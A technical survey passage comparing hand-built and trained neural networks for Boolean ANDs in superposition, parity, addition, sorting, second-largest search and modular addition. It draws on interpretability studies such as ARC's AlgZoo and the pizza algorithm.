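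The readings cannot be exact without this second threshold. For each of the 28 inputs with two active entries, the correct output is a list with a single 1, and for the all-zero input it is a list of zeros. These outputs span 28 dimensions, but the outputs of a linear readout from 14 units span at most 14. By the same argument, any network that computes all the ANDs with one hidden layer and a linear readout will have some error if it has fewer hidden units than ANDs.

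Thresholding each AND separately, however, takes at least one unit per AND, which cancels the saving.

### Exact answers with shared units

Adler and Shavit (2024) avoid this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by applying the thresholds to shared units as well. Their network computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs exactly if at most two inputs are active. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so such networks can be chained.

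In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one AND. Each AND gets a random set of units, its *code*, and both of its inputs connect to exactly those units, which have bias −1. If both inputs are active, every unit in the code outputs 1. Suppose two ANDs have codes of ten units with one unit in common. If one input of each AND is active, the shared unit outputs 1 although neither AND is true, but the average over either code is only 0.1. The next matrix takes these averages and spreads each result over a new code. The remaining errors are small enough that a few more ReLU steps can round values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1.

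If one input belonged to many ANDs, the codes for those ANDs would interfere too much. So Adler and Shavit give each input that appears in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs its own code, much as Hänni and colleagues do for every input. They use a third method for ANDs that combine one of these inputs with a less common one.

The finished weight matrices are dense, although they are built from sparse codes. As in the sorting network, the builder multiplies neighbouring matrices together, in this case one that decodes the previous layer and one that encodes the next. With a million inputs and all constants set to 1, a layer has about 13,800 units and each code uses about 14 of them. About one entry in 1,000 is nonzero in each of the two matrices, but about 63% are nonzero in their product. A dense weight matrix can therefore have a simple, sparse explanation that is hard to see in the matrix itself.

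The network needs a constant number of layers, a width proportional to √m′ × log m′ and a number of parameters proportional to m′(log m′)². (The abstract gives a slightly smaller width.) Adler and Shavit also prove that any such network needs a width of at least √(m′ log m′), up to a constant factor, if each weight has a fixed number of bits. This is because each possible list of ANDs needs different weights. There are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to list 1,000 different ANDs of 1,000 inputs, so the weights must hold about 18,900 bits. At four bits per weight, a single square matrix would need at least 69 rows. The much smaller width of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this bound because it leaves out the readout weights and their list of ANDs never changes.

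A layer of n units can compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many. Allowing v active inputs instead of two multiplies the number of units needed by about v2ᵛ log m. For v = 10, the factor v2ᵛ alone is 10,240.

The required width also depends on how errors are counted, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ball and the Box*. They store m features as random directions, with k features active at a time, and give each AND its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of two features. One badly disturbed feature can cause errors in every AND that contains it, so errors cluster. A rare cluster can keep the average number of errors high even when almost every trial has none. If k is small enough compared with m, the stored layer needs the following width, in multiples of k ln m.

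| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors close to zero | 16 | 4 |
| All ANDs correct in almost every trial | 8 | 2 |

The best threshold is close to 2, because pairs with one active input vastly outnumber pairs with two.

### Looking for codes in trained weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested whether training produces codes like those of the 2024 construction. They divided 16 inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 hidden units to output 1 if both inputs of at least one pair were active. Among the units with positive output weights, the two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights. The weights for x₃ and x₁₁ were positive in units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and those for x₉ and x₁₃ were positive in units 0, 6, 8 and 14. The biases of these units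 were negative, as in the construction. Unlike the construction, the network also had units with negative output weights, which responded when only one input of a pair was active.

The first-layer weights alone are enough to recover the pairs. Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most with its own. This found nearly all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to be accurate.

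But eight ANDs need only eight units, so this network's codes overlapped even though it didn't need superposition. A larger experiment used 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each. With 64 hidden units and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 units with a positive output weight to it and positive weights from all four of its inputs. Random signs would give about two. Errors began once there were as many ANDs as hidden units. Adler and colleagues concede that their networks did not really achieve superposition.

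In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the task of Hänni and colleagues and found a different design. A network with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 hidden units had to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 in all. Each input to a unit had one of two weights, typically 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern, so there are four types of unit for any pair of inputs. The table gives their outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

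| x₁, x₂ | A: 0.1, 0.1 | B: 0.1, −0.25 | C: −0.25, 0.1 | D: −0.25, −0.25 | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many units of each type. Every unit contributes to every output, and this remained true even when there were enough units to give each AND its own.

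Newgas argues, using approximations he does not prove, that the dense design has less noise when few inputs are active because it averages over more units. His comparison assumes p is small in the design of Hänni and colleagues. But for m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 units, their formula p = (log m)²/√d gives about 0.67, so their design would not be sparse at this size either.

The first layer may need to learn very little. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable readout can also recover every AND, to within a small error, from a wide enough layer with random weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, he found a similar pattern of readout weights. Being able to read an AND from a trained layer therefore does not show that the network uses it.

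### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that seemed to learn superposition in training. It had to compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 sparse inputs, with only 50 hidden units. A network without superposition could compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average loss of 0.0833 per active feature, but the trained network's loss was lower.

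Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network represented its inputs as directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a connection around the hidden layer carried them to the output. A little of each input therefore leaked into the other outputs. This is equivalent to training the hidden layer on ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs.

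When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With a random M the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of M up to a point. To test whether M only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss immediately went back to that of the simple solution. But they could not fully explain the trained network. Weights they derived from M alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network.

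In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), the latter of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, removed the leak and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. Changing the power can change which network scores better. A network with errors of 1 and 0 on two features has an average squared error of 0.5, which is better than the 0.64 of a network with an error of 0.8 on both. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so the second network is better.

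Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were systematically somewhat too small. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect. Each input had a code of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to ten to twelve codes. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's code of the same length, the network's largest output was always the one for the second input.

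They then built networks by hand from codes and just three numbers: one weight for units in the code, one for units outside it, and a scale for the output weights. They calculated the output weights from the input weights.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Half the functions exact, half ignored | about 28 |
| Hand-built, random codes | 1.90 |
| Hand-built, regular codes with little overlap | 1.12 |
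| Three numbers with the trained network's codes | 1.13 |
| Trained network | 1.00 |

The hand-built network with regular codes comes close to the trained one without copying its codes. The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. The two papers are compatible because the later one confirms that squared error does not produce superposition in this task even without the leak.

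Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They measured how much a linear reading of one feature picks up from the others. For F features in d units, the average squared interference is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)), or about 0.01 for 100 features in 50 units. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error came within 0.02% of this minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. But random codes also come within 0.05% of it, so a result near the minimum shows only that a network spreads its features evenly.

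Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 published decoder matrices, many of them from sparse autoencoders, which estimate a model's features from its activations. The matrices' interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum, and always higher than that of a random code of the same shape. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum. The larger excess therefore comes from what the model has learned, and the random codes in the hand constructions lack it.

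## Does training find the hand-built solution?

Training can fail to find a hand-built solution even in a network with two units. Suppose gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the error, tunes w₁ and w₂ so that ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) matches |x|. The hand-built solution has the weights 1 and −1. If w₁ starts at 0.3 and w₂ at −0.5, the first unit handles positive inputs, the second handles negative ones, and training reaches 1 and −1. If they start at 0.3 and 0.5, both units output 0 for every negative input, and small changes to the weights don't alter that, so the negative examples have no influence on training. The positive examples raise both weights by 0.1, until they add up to 1 and the output is correct for every positive input. Training then stops, although the network still returns 0 for every negative input.

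With small starting weights and random signs, two units fail in this way half the time. With ten units, all the signs agree only once in 512 attempts on average, so extra units make |x| easier to learn. But several units then usually contribute to the output on each side of zero, so the network computes |x| with different weights from the hand-built ones.

### A transformer for parity

The best-studied failure concerns parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer with two layers that computes parity for strings of any length. It reads a start symbol at position 0, followed by the bits. Each position i also receives the number i/n, where n is the total number of positions, and a value that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. For a string with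 k ones, the network works as follows:

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives every position the values k/n and 1/n.
2. A small ReLU network at each position i computes ReLU((k − i − 1)/n) − 2 ReLU((k − i)/n) + ReLU((k − i + 1)/n). The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. The second attention layer has two heads that work side by side. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their results is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

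In the string 10110, for example, k is 3, so the network marks position 3, which is odd.

Chiang and Cholak's implementation had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence was very low. With 100 positions and an attention strength of 1, it assigns a probability of 0.50004 to the correct answer for a string with an odd number of ones. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values at each position to a fixed spread, can make the confidence as high as desired, but only without the small constant that programmers normally add to avoid dividing by zero.

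Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, the same information about positions, and slightly more values per position. These transformers did not learn parity, and neither did the transformers they trained with many other settings.

The construction suggests why training might not find this solution. One weight, whose correct value is 1, produces the fraction k/n. If the string has 50 ones and this weight is 1.02, the network marks position 51 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.04, it marks position 52 and the answer is right again. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to recover the solution after even a small change.

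The folding network described earlier is just as delicate. It can compute the parity of up to 1,024 bits by adding them up and folding the total ten times. Suppose every fold is 0.1% too low. For a string with 512 ones, the value after the first fold is 0.999 instead of 1, and after the second it is about 0.002 instead of 0. Each later fold roughly doubles the error, so the final output is 0.51, which rounds to 1 instead of 0.

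The bitonic sorter for sixteen numbers also has ten hidden layers, but it doesn't have this problem, because taking a minimum or maximum never amplifies an error. If the weights in each comparator are wrong by up to 0.1%, its outputs are wrong by at most about 0.6% of the largest absolute value in the list. Over ten layers, the errors add up to at most about 6%. Training would still have to find the right wiring, but the sorter tolerates small errors in its weights far better than a folding network does.

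Parity is hard for only some kinds of network. Chiang and Cholak credit Rumelhart and colleagues with showing in 1986 that a feedforward network with random starting weights can learn the parity of strings of one fixed length. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, learn parity easily and continue to work on strings longer than those they were trained on.

### Why parity solutions are so delicate

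Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the failure to how strongly parity depends on every bit. A function's *sensitivity* at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length.

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | What happens when transformers train on it |
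|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | They learn it, but may fail on longer strings |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | Grows like √n | They learn it and handle longer strings well |
| Parity | n | They struggle to learn it and fail on longer strings |

Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit in a long string of n bits usually changes the result only by an amount proportional to 1/n. A transformer has to amplify this small difference to compute parity with confident answers. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides by the spread of the values, which may be close to zero. But a slight change in the weights increases the spread and removes most of the amplification.

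Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this argument. They consider a wide transformer that outputs 1 or −1 according to the parity, and add a small random change to all its weights. However small the change, the average squared difference in the output is at least about 1 for long enough strings. A network that always output 0 would also have an average squared error of 1. The solutions are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute functions much less sensitive to the input.

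Hahn and Rofin trained each transformer on strings of a single length, from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. The solutions for parity became steadily more delicate as the strings grew longer. Those for majority and the first bit were orders of magnitude less delicate and changed little with length. Training can therefore reach parity on short strings, but Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge, so their experiments don't show how often it does.

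The same preference appears with other functions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, labeled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns very long strings and transformers in which every position can read the whole string. It describes the loss landscape around a solution, and they concede that it does not describe the path training takes.

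### Is parity provably unlearnable?

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). They count the strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, but a transformer with random weights, L layers and D values per position almost surely has at least N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) of them, once the length N is large enough. The weights that compute parity with a fixed level of confidence at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights. They call such functions "provably unlearnable".

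Gradient descent can approach exact solutions even when they occupy zero volume in weight space, so zero volume is weak evidence that training will miss them. In the two-unit example, only the weights 1 and −1, in either order, compute |x| exactly. These two points have zero area in the plane of possible weights, but gradient descent moves towards one of them whenever the starting signs differ. The theorem also applies to the first-bit function, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn this function at moderate lengths, and they note that their result applies only to long enough strings.

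The minimum length for the guarantee depends on the transformer. With two layers and 128 values per position, the formula gives N^26.75 strings. There are only 2^N strings of length N, so the guarantee cannot apply to strings shorter than about 206 bits. The experiments of Kövér and colleagues are more informative about ordinary lengths. Transformers trained on majority reached the correct pattern of sensitivities, while those trained on parity did not.

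Chiang and Cholak's construction is unrealistic in some ways, such as needing the length of the whole string to calculate i/n, but this may not be why parity is hard to learn. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give a four-layer construction that needs no layer normalisation and no information about the length in its position codes. It also works if each position can read only earlier ones, as in most language models. They prove that one layer is never enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows only slightly faster than √n. Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that two layers can be enough.

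Hahn and Rofin's theorem about delicate solutions requires position codes to stay bounded, but the codes in the four-layer construction grow with the position. The theorem therefore does not automatically cover this construction. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not test whether training can find it.

### A construction that fixed training

For the first-bit function, a hand calculation led to a change that made training work. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on strings of length 10 were hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The cause is how attention divides its weight. If the first position has a score c and the other n − 1 positions have a score of 0, the first position receives

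eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1)

of the total weight. With c = 5, this is 94% for ten positions but only 13% for a thousand, so the other bits can outweigh the first.

Chiang and Cholak multiplied all attention scores by log n. With c = 2, the first position then receives 92% of the weight when there are ten positions and 99.9% when there are a thousand. With this scaling, transformers trained on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 all reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000. The scaling also improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences were short and the test sentences long, raising the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

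### Writing out the steps

For parity, training the network on the intermediate steps works better. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write, after each bit, the parity of the string so far. Each new value depends only on the current bit and the previous value, so its sensitivity stays small however long the string is. The solutions were no longer delicate, even for strings of around 300 bits.

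Intermediate steps are especially useful when the answer is the parity of a few unknown bits. If the answer depends on 10 bits out of 100, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them, and a nearly correct choice does no better than a random guess. For example, the parity of nine of the ten correct bits matches the answer on exactly half of all strings. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* cites a 1998 lower bound by Kearns, under which a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples at least proportional to nᵏ to find k relevant bits among n. If the training data includes the parity of the first two correct bits as a separate step, the network only has to find the right pair among 4,950 to learn that step.

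*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) arranges the steps in a tree. For four relevant bits, the first two steps each compute the parity of one pair, and the third combines the results. Training begins with all the steps written out and gradually replaces them with blank symbols, so the network has to compute them internally. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits in a string, again with the steps written out.

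In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a transformer learns to compute parity without being given the intermediate values as text. It first learns the parity of a few bits, then of one more bit in each phase, and its last internal state from one phase becomes an extra input in the next. This worked substantially better than training on the same sequence of tasks without the extra input. The theoretical analysis assumes that the extra input already matches the previous parity perfectly. Someone must still choose a series of tasks in which each is only slightly harder than the one before.

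### The smallest network that adds

Addition allows a more direct comparison, because many people have tried both building and training the smallest possible network for it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains the AdderBoard, a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the test also includes ten special cases, such as very long carries. The contest ranks networks with hand-set weights separately from trained ones. In mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Both had 100% accuracy.

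These counts leave out much of the design, because weights that a network reuses count only once and fixed formulas for positions do not count at all. The sixfold gap therefore reflects the contestants' ingenuity as well as the difficulty of training.

Some hand-set entries rely on values that training would have trouble reaching. For example, an entry with 36 parameters makes attention fall tenfold with each step back through the digits. With such weights, a network can detect a carry by adding the column totals, counting each column a tenth as much as the one to its left. In 47 + 53, the tens column totals 9 and the units column 10, which gives 9 + 10/10 = 10, so there is a carry into the hundreds. In 47 + 52, the sum is 9 + 9/10 = 9.9, so there is no carry. Over ten columns, the network may have to tell 9.999999999 from 10. Standard 32-bit numbers are not precise enough for this, which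 probably explains why the entry uses 64-bit arithmetic.

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, that was not on the April list. The network passed all 10,010 tests. It reads and writes numbers with the lowest digit first, which makes carries much easier. When it computes a digit of the sum, it has already written the previous one. That digit and the two input digits in its column determine whether there is a carry. The network therefore needs only five earlier digits, those three and the two input digits in the current column. This order helps in much the same way as the written steps do for parity.

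The training data mattered too. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. Only about one random sum in 44,000 has a carry that passes through at least five such columns in a row. Zarechnev and Claude therefore included many sums with long carries early in training and phased them out on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter network trained this way succeeded from all three random starts they tried. With their earlier method, which used fewer such sums and phased them out according to the network's accuracy, a 75-parameter network succeeded from only about one start in ten. Three starts is a small sample, however, since all three would succeed one time in eight even if the true success rate were 50%.

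Training did not find the 57-parameter design by itself. Zarechnev and Claude began with 242 parameters and repeatedly inspected the trained network for patterns they could turn into rules. In one version, the ten digits lay almost exactly on a circle, so they replaced two radii with one. They also took an idea from a hand-set 40-parameter entry, which rotates one set of attention values so that two positions can attend to each other differently.

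Zarechnev and Claude estimate that a trained network needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-set one. That figure compares their network with a hand-set entry of 40 parameters; against the 10-parameter entry, the ratio is 5.7. They attribute some of the extra parameters to the less abrupt carry thresholds that training produces. The test contains only numbers of up to ten digits, so a perfect score does not show that a network can add longer ones.

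### A penalty on weights

Penalizing unnecessary weights can also help training find the solution. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) tests this on the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. A graph neural network updates each point's value from those of its neighbours. The one tested had two layers and many more parameters than one round of the algorithm needs. Its architecture already took the minimum over neighbours, so training only had to find the weights used before and after that operation.

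When training included an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training error, the weights came close to a sparse implementation of a round of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Without the penalty, they did not, and the network had a higher test error, including on graphs larger than those in its training data.

The network for |x| shows why a penalty on the absolute values of the weights can favour a hand-built solution. Suppose training also adjusts the output weights, and several units share the slope of 1 for positive inputs. A unit with input weight w and output weight a contributes a slope of wa. For a slope of c, the penalty is smallest when both weights are √c, which adds 2√c. One unit that produces the whole slope therefore adds 2, while two units that produce half each add about 2.83. The network with the smallest penalty has one unit on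 each side of zero, with weights of 1 and −1 as in the hand-built version. A penalty on the squares of the weights does not have this effect, because it is 2 for either one unit or two.

The penalty also removes parts of the network that don't affect its output on the training data. Suppose a network for shortest paths contains an unneeded term 0.3 ReLU(x − 10), and no distance in the training graphs exceeds 10. The term is always zero in training, so minimizing the error does not remove it. On a larger graph with a distance of 25, it adds 4.5 to the answer. An L1 penalty shrinks its weights to zero during training. But the penalty also pulls the necessary weights slightly below their correct values, so the trained network is close to the construction but not equal to it.

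### Starting from the construction

If the builder puts an algorithm into the network, training does not have to find it. Petersen and colleagues (2021), whose work Huybrechs discusses, build in a sorting network this way. They want a network to learn the sizes of its inputs from information about their order. For this to work well, the sorting network's comparators have to be smooth.

An exact comparator either swaps two numbers or leaves them where they are. A small change in the numbers usually does not affect that decision, so the decision provides no gradient for training. One way to smooth it is to replace the two options with a mixture. For inputs x and y, let

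p = 1/(1 + e^(−(y − x)/t)),

where t controls the amount of smoothing. The smoothed minimum is px + (1 − p)y and the smoothed maximum is (1 − p)x + py. For x = 3, y = 2 and t = 1, p is about 0.27, so the outputs are 2.27 and 2.73 instead of 2 and 3.

A smaller t makes the comparator more accurate but harder to train through. With t = 0.1, the smoothed minimum is about 2.00005, but p changes about 430 times less when the difference between x and y changes slightly. This is why Petersen and colleagues train with sorting networks that sort only approximately.

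Milkert, Hyde and Laine similarly start training from a hand-built folding structure. In both cases a person chose the algorithm before training began, so the results show that gradient descent can use a construction, but not that it would have found the construction from random weights.

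## Which algorithms do trained networks use?

Petersen and colleagues built smoothed comparators into the network before training it. To find out whether training itself produces comparators, researchers have to train a network without built-in ones on an ordering task and then analyze how it computes its answer. Several groups have done this for sorting, finding the largest number and finding the second-largest.

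### Sorting one number at a time

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with a single attention layer to sort lists of ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50. The transformer reads the list and writes it in ascending order, adding each number it writes to its next input. After training, it sorted with 100% accuracy.

The layer has two attention heads. Multiplying a head's weight matrices together gives two readable tables. The first gives an attention score for every pair of a last-written number and a list entry. Scores are highest for entries slightly above the last number written and mostly fall as the entries get larger. The second table gives each attended entry's effect on the output, which is mainly to make that same entry more likely. Together, the heads find the smallest entry above the last number written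 and copy it. For the list 8, 3, 5, once the transformer has written 3, the entry 5 gets more attention than 8, so 5 comes next.

Huang and colleagues extracted the same procedure from a different sorting transformer. The procedure has no comparators, which take two entries and return them in order. It would write a repeated number only once, but the training lists had no repeats.

The two heads divide the numbers between them in a way that has no counterpart in a hand-built sorter. Early in training, both copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they split the range into blocks, and each head copies only the numbers in its own blocks. At the same point, the region of good weights around the solution widens, which Urdshals and Urdshals take as a sign of a simpler solution. Without weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, the split still appears but is weaker.

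This division depends on the training data. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were 2.2 apart on average instead of 4.7, one head copied every number and the other slightly counteracted it. Replacing the second head's output with its average left the accuracy unchanged and increased the loss only slightly.

A comparator works the same way however far apart its two numbers are, but the transformer gives the correct next number a lower probability when it is far away. In three groups of large jumps that each made up less than 0.5% of the training data, the average loss was between 0.30 and 0.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of 54% to 74% for the correct number, compared with 96% to 98% for the common jumps. Urdshals and Urdshals describe their account of the mechanism as approximate and tried only three random starts for the main version.

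### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no ReLU units, and they differ only in their random seeds. On average, they get 99.92% of all possible lists right.

A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in its value, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention. In the list (10, 13, 12, 5), 13 gets 76% of the attention, 12 gets 22% and 10 gets 2%, so the output is 13.

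Unlike a tournament, which compares numbers in pairs, this method weighs all the numbers at once. It works only because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. If the other three numbers are all 1 less than the largest, the largest still gets 53% of the attention. If there were four such numbers, they would together get 54%, and the same weights would produce the wrong answer.

Gross and colleagues tested this account by setting to zero the attention scores that depend on a number's position in the list, which should not matter if the account is right. Average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. They also found that the head does not reliably copy numbers below about 7, but this does little harm because only about one list in 7,000 contains no larger number.

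They then used the account to prove how accurate the transformers are. One proof is to run a transformer on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different values. Because of how attention mixes its inputs, a transformer that is right on the relevant simple lists must also be right on the more varied lists built from the same values. This proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and needs about four million times fewer operations than running every list.

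A shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. This fact doesn't explain small irregularities in the weights, so a short proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. For the hand-built comparator, a few lines of algebra prove that the output is correct for every pair of real numbers.

### Comparators in tiny recurrent networks

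Neither of these transformers has ReLU units, so neither could have contained ReLU comparators. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, allows a fairer test. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and then score each position, and the highest-scoring position is the answer. The scores vary continuously with the numbers in the list, even though the answer changes abruptly.

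In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network for this case has two hidden units and ten parameters, and it gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 lists. By analysing its weights, ARC arrived at a hand-built version that makes no errors. When that version reads the first number x, its two units output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). When it reads the second number y, they output

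ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).

The score for the first position is the first final output minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For 3 followed by −1, the units output 3 and 0, then 0 and 4. The scores are therefore −4 and 4, and the higher score marks the second position as the one with the smaller number.

These are the two units that compare x and y in the four-unit comparator. The network doesn't need the other two, which carry a value, because it returns a position. The trained weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones but different sizes. The errors occur because, for some inputs, the scores weight the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000.

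The network for lists of ten numbers has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that units 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Let M be the largest number before the current one, or 0 if no earlier number was positive. When the network reads x, unit 2 outputs approximately M, unit 4 outputs approximately ReLU(x − M), and unit 7 outputs approximately ReLU(M − x). The table shows their idealised outputs for the numbers 3, 1 and 5.

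| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Largest so far (unit 2 + unit 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The last column uses the comparator's formula for the maximum, M + ReLU(x − M). The minimum, M − ReLU(M − x), can also be computed by subtracting unit 7 from unit 2. Training has therefore produced all the parts of a comparator, at least approximately. One unit is enough to carry M because M is never negative.

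The parts of the network that ARC could trace use these units for something else. Unit 1 adds units 2 and 4 and subtracts unit 7, which recovers the latest number instead of the minimum. Unit 1 uses that number to help compute the largest number so far with one recent entry left out. Leaving out each entry of a list in turn gives its *leave-one-out maxima*, and the lowest of these is the second-largest entry. For the list (3, 9, 5), the maxima are 9, 5 and 9, so the second-largest entry is 5.

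ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 units to units in the hand-built one. ARC's formulas cover five of the 16, and most of the other eleven are more densely connected.

In a comment thread on the release, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, readers describe further progress. One closely fitted the outputs of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest values so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy. These analyses are informal, and the readers call them incomplete.

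ARC requires an explanation of a network to let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. ARC can do this for the ten-parameter network, but would consider doing it for the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

### Addition modulo 59

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 59 as that number, 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. For whole numbers from 0 to 58, three hidden units are enough to compute this exactly. If s is the sum of the two inputs, the answer is

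s − 59 (ReLU(s − 58) − ReLU(s − 59)).

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 networks on this task, each with 512 ReLU units. The networks are simplified transformers whose attention always weighs the two inputs equally. They receive each number as a separate symbol, not as a quantity, and score each of the 59 possible answers. After training, they were right on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, but they did not use the formula above.

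The networks place the numbers around a circle. The one that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four circles. On the first, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 12/59 of the full circle, and on the others it is 18/59, 21/59 and 22/59. On each circle, the network adds a and b as follows:

1. It averages the points for a and b, which gives a point whose direction is halfway between them, or exactly opposite.
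2. The ReLU layer doubles the angle of that direction, which gives the angle of a + b. Going past a full turn subtracts 59 automatically.
3. Each possible answer c gets a higher score the closer its angle is to the doubled one.

Zhong and colleagues had described this procedure in 2023 and named it the "pizza" algorithm, but they had only observed that the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues explain how it does so. Each unit has a preferred angle φ. If the halfway direction has angle θ, the unit outputs a multiple of ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), and its output weights favour answers near the angle 2φ. Adding up many such units approximates an integral over all preferred angles. For a possible answer at angle γ,

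∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ − γ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ).

The right-hand side is largest when γ = 2θ, which is the angle of the correct answer.

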